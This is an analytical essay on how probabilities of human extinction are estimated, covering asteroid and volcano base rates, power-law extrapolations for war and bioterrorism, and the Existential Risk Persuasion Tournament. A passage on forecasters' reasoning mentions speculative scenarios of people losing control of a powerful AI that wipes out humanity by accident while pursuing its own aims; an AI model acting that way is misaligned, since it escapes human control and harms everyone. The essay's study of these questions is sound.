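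How early science could have developed is still open to dispute. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite art and advanced tools from parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing varied, but making those tools is far less advanced than dating fossils. Several societies invented writing separately, all within roughly the last 6,000 years, which may mean that the later steps towards science need long preparation or a stable climate.

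Evidence from other animals largely avoids the problem, because humans could still have evolved if a distantly related mammal had died out. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is about one extinction per 560,000 years for a typical species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows about one mass extinction every 30 million years, even counting the lesser ones. These figures all suggest rates well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, but the mammal estimate is above the tighter limit of 1 in 870,000. The tighter limit also treats the genus *Homo* as one survivor, although every species in it except ours has died out. The limit of 1 in 87,000, which is based on our own species, therefore seems safer to use.

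### Asteroids

Researchers who study asteroids can combine a frequency with a causal pathway. Small impacts happen often enough to count, by the fireballs they make in the atmosphere or the craters they leave. Impacts become rarer with size in a fairly regular way, so a curve fitted to the counts gives a rate for sizes that nobody has seen hit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected published estimates of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide, and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 kilometres wide.

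A fivefold increase in width thus makes an impact about twelve times rarer. Continuing that slope to 10 kilometres would give one impact about every 18 million years. But the last known impact of that size, which made the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, happened 66 million years ago, and a gap that long would have only about a 1 in 40 chance at that rate. The mismatch doesn't discredit either estimate, since they come from different studies and a line through two points is crude, but it shows how soon extrapolation can go wrong.

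The estimated risk from asteroids depends on how large one must be to cause a global catastrophe. The main danger is that dust and sulphur compounds block sunlight and crops fail worldwide. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts big enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years, and some researchers think a 1-kilometre asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Baum proposes treating any asteroid over 100 metres as a possible cause of one, because nobody knows how well civilisation would cope. Counting every 1-kilometre impact gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century, while counting only the rarer impacts that seriously disrupt photosynthesis gives 1 in 150,000. Research on dust, sunlight and food is needed to settle which threshold is right, because counting more impacts can't.

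These rates describe an average century, but astronomers can estimate the risk in this one by tracking the asteroids themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review reports that they have tracked 95 per cent of the asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, and puts the chance that one will hit in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. A rough calculation supports that figure. If none of the tracked asteroids is on course for the Earth, the risk comes from the remaining 5 per cent, and 5 per cent of the average century's 1 in 5,000 is 1 in 100,000.

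Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets is about an eighth of the 1 in 120,000 chance of a large asteroid impact. If large asteroids account for nearly all of his estimate, he in effect gives such an impact a 12 per cent chance of ending humanity's potential, a figure that cannot be derived from astronomical observations.

No such survey exists for volcanoes, and published estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres range from one every 17,000 years to one every 1.1 million years. If the highest rate is right, our species has lived through about twelve of them, so most can't come close to killing everyone. People in South Africa did well both before and after the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago, the most severe in the last 2 million years. A hazard's frequency is therefore only an upper limit on how often it causes extinction, and the true rate may be far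 lower.

### Choosing the reference class

Anyone who uses a base rate has to decide which cases to count. A steel road bridge with leaking joints can be grouped with all road bridges, with steel bridges of its age, or with bridges that have leaking joints, and each group has a different rate of collapse. Choosing among them is the *reference-class problem*. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and an event without precedent has no exact match. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize estimates of extinction from AI for lacking such a match.

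The problem arose when Thorstad criticized Ord's estimate for natural pandemics. He wrote that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic to produce even one existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that he should have considered repeats of natural pandemics of any sort, since a few might kill more than half or even 90 per cent of those they infect. The commenter's reference class is better because Ord's claim was about whatever pandemic comes next, but it is much harder to find cases for. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and Thorstad found only one confirmed extinction of a mammal by disease, a rat on Christmas Island.

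*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* notes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe of the kind it studies. We therefore can't place a danger far above the base rate merely because it comes from a technology. The essay recommends looking for technologies that resemble the causes of past catastrophes, such as natural disasters, newly arrived organisms that copy themselves, and organised groups of people seeking land or power. An engineered virus, unlike a new dishwasher, resembles the organisms on this list. But deciding which resemblances matter requires a view of how catastrophes happen, so a base rate for a new danger already depends on some causal explanation.

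Species extinctions are an attractive reference class because there are so many of them. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, which would give humanity a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. It also counts about 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900. That is nearly 2 per cent of the 29,400 species in the study in little more than a century, or roughly 80 times the background rate.

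The higher, modern rate is a poor guide to human extinction because people caused most of those losses, by hunting animals and clearing their habitats. Humans face no competitor that could do the same to them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also note that humans have a large population, a wide range and a varied diet, which tend to protect a species. Someone who expects a more capable competitor to appear could argue that the modern rate is relevant, but that argument would depend on the expected competitor rather than on the number of vertebrates lost.

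### Extending a power law

No biological catastrophe on the scale of extinction has been recorded, so *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk using several indirect methods. The table converts the paper's yearly estimates to estimates per century, assuming a constant rate.

| Method | Estimate for biological extinction risk | Per century |
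|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference (engineered pandemics) | 2% by 2100 | about 1 in 50 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 1.6 × 10^−8 to 8 × 10^−7 a year | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law for terrorism | 1.4 × 10^−6 a year | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law for war | 5 × 10^−7 a year | about 1 in 20,000 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 12,000, and Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is higher than any of them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their numbers initial guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

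For pathogen research, they began with an American risk assessment that put the yearly chance of a laboratory accident in the United States causing a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. They then gave each such pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". Records of accidents can inform the early steps, but no observed frequency supports the last one. Choosing 1 in 100 instead would make the final estimate a hundred times higher.

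The other two calculations use a *power law*, a pattern in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor:

P(an attack kills at least *x* people) = *x*^(−*a*)

For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, earlier research had found that *a* was about 0.5, which makes an attack with ten times the deaths about three times rarer. The formula then gives a chance of about 1 in 70,000 that an attack would kill over 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that one this deadly would lead to extinction. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed one new war every two years. They also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that killed over 5 billion people, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

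Thorstad finds little credible support for these estimates and considers power laws a doubtful basis for any estimate of existential biological risk. He adds that even the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord is orders of magnitude below his 1 in 30. That is a fair objection to citing power laws in support of Ord's number, but it doesn't show that the lower estimate is right.

If the formula held without limit, about a third of the attacks that killed more than 5 billion people would kill more than 50 billion, which is more people than exist. The pattern must therefore break down at some size, but we can't tell from the data where, because recorded attacks are far smaller. The cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attacks in Japan in the 1990s were among the largest of their kind, and they injured thousands of people, roughly a millionth of 5 billion.

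Small changes to the exponent also have a large effect when extrapolating this far. Raising it from 0.41 to 0.8, about the range of published values for war, lowers the estimated share of wars that kill 5 billion people from about 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 57 million. The count of attacks is also doubtful, because the formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Counting only lethal attacks would reduce their figure for terrorism about fortyfold.

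Many reported power laws may not be power laws. *Rah Power Laws* quotes a complaint by Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter in *Science* that there is usually too little data, and nearly always too little knowledge of the mechanism, to identify a power law usefully. A known mechanism may show where the pattern has to stop. A disease that has killed 5 billion people in connected cities would have to reach isolated islands to kill the rest, and the casualty counts of past attacks contain no information about whether it would.

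*Can a war cause human extinction?* discusses an estimate, based on the work of the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, that any new war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. At one new war every two years, that comes to about 1.5 per cent per century, or fifteen times Ord's figure for nuclear war. The essay objects that very large events often become rare faster than a power law predicts. In a comment on the essay, a researcher who had published such estimates agreed that they were probably too high, but he thought the essay's preferred alternative was so tiny that "something must be going wrong".

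His suspicion seems justified, because the alternative is also a curve extended far past the data. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident in a curve that gives practically no chance of an extinction-level war, and gives the remaining 5 per cent to the power law. They should then put the chance that a new war reaches that level at about 1.5 in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from the power law, which they think is probably wrong. Ord and colleagues' formula, which allows for the chance that a safety argument is flawed, applies to statistical models in the same way.

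### Technologies without a record

The survival formula also shows why humanity's long record of survival can't limit the risk from a new danger. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35 from them would still have left a 10 per cent chance of surviving that long, and a risk of 1 in 100 would have left about 45 per cent, so survival since 1945 rules out very little. For a weapon that nobody has built yet, the number of years is zero. The formula then gives a survival probability of e^0, or 1, whatever the yearly risk, so every possible risk fits the record equally well. The 200,000 years that humans have already survived don't help, because the weapon didn't exist during them.

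This applies to Thorstad's use of experts who found little empirical support for alarm about amateur biology. A reader of his essay commented that there could be no empirical evidence in 2023 of what amateurs might do with the biotechnology of 2085, even if that technology will be extremely dangerous. That is true, but it doesn't help Ord much, because without a record, frequencies can't support a high figure any more than a low one. Vaccines and protective equipment will presumably improve by 2085 as well.

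Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000 for natural causes. Both probabilities are judgements, and the second depends on the step for which Ord later found no known scientific pathway. The example shows how easily a human-made danger could exceed the natural limit, but not that one did.

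Frequencies are still useful for estimating parts of a new danger. Laboratories have accidents whether or not the pathogen is new, so records of past accidents can replace a guess about how often pathogens escape. Estimating what happens after an unprecedented pathogen escapes requires other evidence.

### Failed predictions of the end of the world

The long record of failed predictions of the end of the world is a poor base rate for extinction, although sceptics often cite it as a reason to dismiss the latest warning. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Any list of such predictions must therefore show no successes, however well or badly the forecasters judged the danger, so it adds little to the fact that humanity has survived.

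Failed predictions of the end of the world are better evidence about the people who make them than about the risk itself. If people make such predictions about as often when there is no danger as when there is, another prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It should hardly change anyone's credence, and it isn't a reason to lower that credence.

The predictions also form a very mixed reference class. Many prophets claimed to be certain of a date, so they were refuted when the day passed. Someone who gives a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe by 2120 thinks it probably won't happen, so an uneventful century would be almost no evidence against them. Teller's fear about the atmosphere belongs to a smaller group of warnings that included a physical mechanism, and his colleagues could reject it by examining the mechanism, without waiting for the outcome.

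A fairer test would use warnings of disasters that leave survivors, because then people can record the warnings that came true as well as those that didn't. It would also have to include reassurances that failed, such as those of the designers of Castle Bravo and of NASA's managers, who put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000. *Don't Worry*, an essay on overconfident claims of impossibility, recalls two errors described by the writer Arthur C. Clarke. One is a failure of nerve, in which people don't accept what their own extrapolations imply. The other is a failure of imagination, in which they don't consider that anything may lie outside what they know.

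## When expert opinion can stand in for reasons

When there are no past cases to count and no pathway to measure, people who want a probability usually ask an expert. Most people who repeat Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics have never studied a pathogen, and accept the figure because of who gave it. That can be reasonable, just as a driver who knows nothing about steel can reasonably take an engineer's word that a bridge is safe without checking the calculations.

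Suppose an engineer tells a man how likely a bridge is to collapse but doesn't explain her estimate. He has good reason to trust her if she has judged many similar bridges and usually been right. He should also want her to have seen evidence that he hasn't, such as the inspection reports. A second engineer's agreement should make him more confident only if the second didn't copy the first. More generally, a bare number can stand in for reasons when the expert has a good record on similar questions, access to relevant evidence, and independence from the other experts. Without these, the number gains no support from being repeated, however many people repeat it.

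### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts on particular dangers (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). There were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (report quoted in tastylive, *Fight Club*). The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce figures both groups could accept (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*).

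Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended measuring the second skill on questions that are hard to score objectively. The table gives each group's median forecast for events by 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10 per cent of humans die within five years.

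| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 12 per cent or more, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less.

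The organisers noted that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, where the gap was 2.6 for AI and about 0.5 for nuclear war. But the experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. In relative terms, the groups disagreed nearly as much about nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945, as about AI systems that nobody had yet built.

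The experts' 0.55 per cent is also more than five times Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, although Ord's figure covers the wider category of existential catastrophe. The experts may have had in mind the pathway to extinction that Ord found missing, but a reader can't tell from the number whether they did.

Participants argued for four months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would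 be.

Some participants gave more ordinary explanations for the lack of agreement in comments on the announcement. They had argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. So the tournament's failure to produce agreement is only weak evidence that no discussion could produce it.

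### A record on similar questions

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) report in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly when they predicted more than twelve months ahead. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on long-range forecasters, so nobody knows whether short-range skill carries over to long-range questions.

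The tournament also included questions with early answers, which made it possible to look for a connection. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

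Both groups underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four such tests, experts gave the actual results an average probability of about 25 per cent and superforecasters about 10 per cent. But experts were further off than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

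The experts' better results on AI give some reason to prefer their view of how fast the technology will improve, but much less reason to prefer their view of whether people could recover from a first serious failure, which is where superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction, were also all close to zero.

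In other fields, researchers can weight experts by their track records. In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, they ask experts calibration questions whose answers are known or easily found, and give more weight to those who come closest. Beard and colleagues report that this often beats a simple average, but they consider it poorly suited to existential risk because there is no obvious way to relate success on near-term questions to success on questions about unprecedented events.

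Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example of a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is no reason to expect aliens. People who forecast extinction likewise have almost no record on similar questions, and it is also unclear whether skill at estimating such small probabilities can be measured at all.

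### Evidence that other people lack

AI researchers and nuclear strategists know things about their fields that most outsiders don't, and their probability estimates deserve extra trust if that knowledge bears on extinction. When Narayanan and Kapoor read participants' written reasons, they found no quantitative models, especially for what would happen after someone built a powerful AI. One idea was that such a system might try to cool the planet to make computers run faster, and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

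These are possible stories on the scale used for the bridge. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge that made their hunches more credible than anyone else's. That conclusion seems too strong for the early steps, because people who follow AI closely gave better forecasts of its progress. Most of the disagreement is about the later steps, and it is hard to see what an expert could have observed about those that others haven't.

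Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that something besides specialist evidence influenced their answers. Evidence about how AI systems behave should not raise anyone's estimate for pandemics. A general belief that civilisation is fragile could raise all three estimates. That belief may be correct, but specialists in one technology have no obvious advantage in judging it.

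A later study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025, in *Risk Analysis*), examined whether the groups disagreed because they had seen different evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. The "concerned" participants gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20 per cent chance, and the "skeptical" ones gave it 0.12 per cent. The two sides worked together to find the questions that could be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

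The journalist Dylan Matthews argued, in an article excerpted on Ethics and Psychology, that unequal access to information couldn't explain the gap between the two sides. If it did, exposure to so much new information and so many contrary opinions would have changed people's views more. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, neither side can ask to be trusted because it has information the other lacks.

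Part of the gap may be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. If the annual risk stayed constant, 0.12 per cent by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5 per cent over 1,000 years. A sceptic who thinks the long-run risk is much higher than that must expect most of it to come after 2100, which a reader couldn't tell from the 0.12 per cent alone.

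Experts with relevant evidence may also give a poor first answer. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many denied that this could happen. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and then asked what properties such a disease would need. The experts gave useful answers and agreed reasonably well. One still called such a disease impossible, but now because they thought public health measures would always be enough to stop it. Other people can test that claim against past epidemics, unlike the original denial.

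### Independence from other experts

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views separately. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them regard existential risk as a priority. A group of people who read the same few books and discuss them with one another may hold far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

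titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines how a single guess might spread. A well-known thinker gives a new danger a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Others have that number in mind when they make their own estimates, and outsiders then notice that several clever people have said about 5 per cent. Had the first guess been 0.1 per cent, the consensus might have formed there instead.

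Who chooses to become an expert matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often go into AI research because they already believe AI can change the world, and that people worried about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. In the tournament, 51 per cent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters, and a commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. These are reasons to give the experts' agreement less weight, but they don't show that the experts are wrong, since someone who studied a danger with an open mind and found it serious would also be likely to keep working on it.

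When experts talk to one another, they share evidence but become less independent. Structured methods are meant to let them share evidence and stay independent. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In a newer method called IDEA, experts argue directly but give their final estimates anonymously. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of such methods, but warn that discussion sometimes pushes people towards the most extreme views in the group. One participant in the tournament wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

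### How the question changes the answer

A person with a well-founded credence should give roughly the same answer however they are asked for it. The tournament's organisers tested this on members of the public, and titotal quotes the result. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2 per cent. The organisers then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median became 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

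The first figure fell by a factor of about 750,000 and the second by about 600,000. Since the new version changed both the format and the examples, we can't tell which mattered more. Percentages may push answers up, because in everyday life they mostly describe events with a fair chance of happening, and the lightning and lottery examples may push answers down. Either way, most of these people can't have had a stable view before the survey.

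An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's own participants, because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still matter a great deal. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' median for AI a thousandfold, it would fall from 0.38 per cent to about 1 in 260,000. Nobody knows how much of the experts' figure comes from the way the organisers asked, and nobody will until someone runs the same test on experts.

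Estimates can also depend on whether a survey asks for a quick impression or a worked forecast. In a survey published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.15 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2100. This was lower than the 2022 figure, but the survey had asked for their intuitive impression, so the difference doesn't show that superforecasters had become less worried.

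Experts' answers vary even more widely for the near future. titotal plots AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction in roughly the next five years, which run from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a ten-billion-fold range. One reason may be that the question sets no lower limit on the answer. By contrast, someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, so even a bad guess stays within five or six orders of magnitude.

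titotal also describes a well-meaning habit that makes answers too high. A man called Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, so he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed has treated his ignorance of volcanoes as if it were evidence that eruptions are fairly common.

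### Combining answers that differ

When experts disagree, a survey usually reports a single figure for the group, and the choice of average can affect that figure more than the choice of experts. Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction from some danger at 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent. The table shows three ways to combine their answers, and how each result is affected if one expert changes their mind.

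| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The highest rises from 10% to 90% | 18.2% | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| The lowest falls from 0.001% to one in a trillion | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| The lowest falls to 0 | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is appropriate for someone who thinks that one of the five experts has the right figure and that each is equally likely to be that one. It is also the average that gave about 15 per cent in Bates's simulation of AI risk. But the most worried expert's figure makes up nine-tenths of the total, so relying on the result requires a good reason to give that expert as much weight as the others.

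The geometric mean suits a different situation, in which all five are estimating the same risk and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. One extremely low estimate can greatly reduce the result, and a single zero makes it zero. In practice, some people do answer zero, as when 10 of 161 tournament participants put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at exactly 0.

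The median limits the influence of extreme answers in both directions by ignoring how far they are from the middle. That makes sense if extreme answers are mostly mistakes, but less so if a minority of experts have noticed a danger that the rest have missed. The tournament's headline figures are medians, so they don't show how much the high answers would raise the mean. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, so their arithmetic mean must have been at least about 3.8 per cent, and was probably well above that.

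On the tournament's short-run questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores. Combining answers works well when people's mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out. If most experts share a bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect for AI, the average will have it too.

Averaging experts' probabilities gives the wrong answer when the experts have different evidence. Suppose everyone starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000, and two experts then each find a different, independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Each expert's estimate will be about 1 in 100, and so will any average of the two. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would estimate about 1 in 11. If both experts had instead read the same report, 1 in 100 would be correct. Readers can't tell from the estimates alone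 whether the experts share evidence, so they need to know at least some of the experts' reasons to combine the estimates properly.

### Weak estimates that people keep citing

Before the tournament, Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about how likely various existential hazards are. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. The review rated individual opinions "very low" for handling uncertainty and "high" for being easy to produce. It rated structured methods such as Delphi higher for handling uncertainty but lower for ease.

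They also found that researchers in the field often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. People who study existential risk widely cite Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Even two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from research on influenza viruses got results more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

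Beard and colleagues blame this partly on reputation. A precise figure from a famous person is easy to repeat. People who admit to being very unsure may seem less credible, and those who set out their reasoning make it easier for others to find a mistake. Beard and colleagues suggest stating the method and the uncertainty every time. They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use separate terms for how likely something is and how confident their writers are in that judgement. If an asteroid specialist and an AI researcher both said 1 in 1,000, readers would then know that only the asteroid specialist expected the figure to hold up.

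Beard and colleagues noted in their review that no superforecasters had yet tried to predict human extinction, and recommended bringing methods like theirs into the field. Two years later the tournament used such methods on a large scale, and its two groups ended about as far apart as they began. Beard and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, citing a study of sea-level rise by Bamber and Aspinall, who argued that structured interviews with experts can measure uncertainty but can't overcome it.

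## Whether an unexplained number can be checked or updated

If someone gives a probability of extinction without reasons, other people can test it in only two ways. They can check how the person's other forecasts turned out, or watch whether the number changes sensibly in response to new evidence. Both tests work well for weather forecasters but are much harder to apply to a small probability of something that has never happened.

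### Induction, deduction and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their July 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that a forecaster has basically three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is induction, which means counting similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. The second is deduction from a trusted model of how things work. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, for example, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and only the jewel's location is uncertain. A forecaster who can do neither can still offer a subjective judgement and ask the sceptic to trust it.

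Induction needs a reference class of similar past events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has no useful one. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't learn from these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but reply that extinction from AI is much less like anything in the past than a Greek exit was.

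Deducing a probability requires a theory. Physicists have one for asteroids, and can use data from nuclear tests to calculate what it would take to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, people have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far more tenuous than anything in the asteroid models. It also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

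They argue that a subjective probability without a reference class or a theory is only a guess, and that calling it a judgement hides what is missing. They concede that people can't always explain their intuitive reasoning. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. But her colleagues can check how often she has been right, which nobody can do for a forecaster of extinction.

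This is a fair account of a single unexplained number, but it fits less well when a probability is built from several steps. Some of Carlsmith's six premises about AI can be estimated partly by induction. For example, trends in cost and performance help predict whether powerful systems will become affordable. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because forecasters can build up a record on them. The steps that lack a reference class or a theory are mostly those that come after someone has built the system. A reader can see this if the estimate sets out each step separately instead of giving only a single figure.

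People who defend such forecasts agree with Ord that a number is clearer than a word. A number also commits its holder to other numbers. Suppose a woman gives extinction from AI a 1 in 10,000 chance, without reasons, and adds that a certain kind of AI-assisted attack on a power grid would raise her figure to 1 in 100. Her present figure has to cover the case in which the attack happens, so

P(attack) × P(extinction given attack) ≤ P(extinction)

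and she can't consistently give the attack more than a 1 in 100 chance. If two such attacks follow within a few years, other people have good evidence that she misjudged something, although she never explained herself. The check works only because she gave a second number, and it tests her view of attacks more than her view of extinction.

### What the world can correct

In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his sums against the records, and would have found the error if he had doubled the figure. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with people's probabilities of doom from AI, and asks what outcome would show that someone who says 30 per cent was wrong.

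That question alone proves little, because no single outcome refutes a 30 per cent chance of rain either. The essay goes further and claims that no observation could settle a disagreement between 95 per cent and 50 per cent, which is wrong if both figures have a date. If both people mean a catastrophe by 2100 and humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, the first person will have given that outcome a 5 per cent chance and the second 50 per cent, so it favours the second by a likelihood ratio of 10.

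The objection is much stronger when the probabilities are small. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, the first gives survival a 99 per cent chance and the second 99.99 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so survival would be practically no evidence for one estimate over the other. If extinction does happen, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. Survival would therefore count heavily against a confident prediction of extinction, but the outcome can hardly be used to tell whether a small probability was far too high or far too low.

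Some intermediate claims come with earlier dates. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked the 22 people who spent eight weeks on their disagreement about AI when it would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. If the displacement does not happen, that could count against the concerned group's forecast within a few decades, but against the sceptics' forecast only after about four centuries.

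Cosmos Institute argues that a person who gives only a number can replace one story about how AI might kill everyone with a different one, and raise the figure from 5 to 7.5 per cent, without contradicting anything they have said. If they had written down a pathway, the change would be noticeable. The essay also borrows Alan Hájek's argument that the reference-class problem affects subjective probabilities too. Before giving a one-off event a probability, a person has to decide whether to treat it as a new technology going wrong, a species dying out or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different figure.

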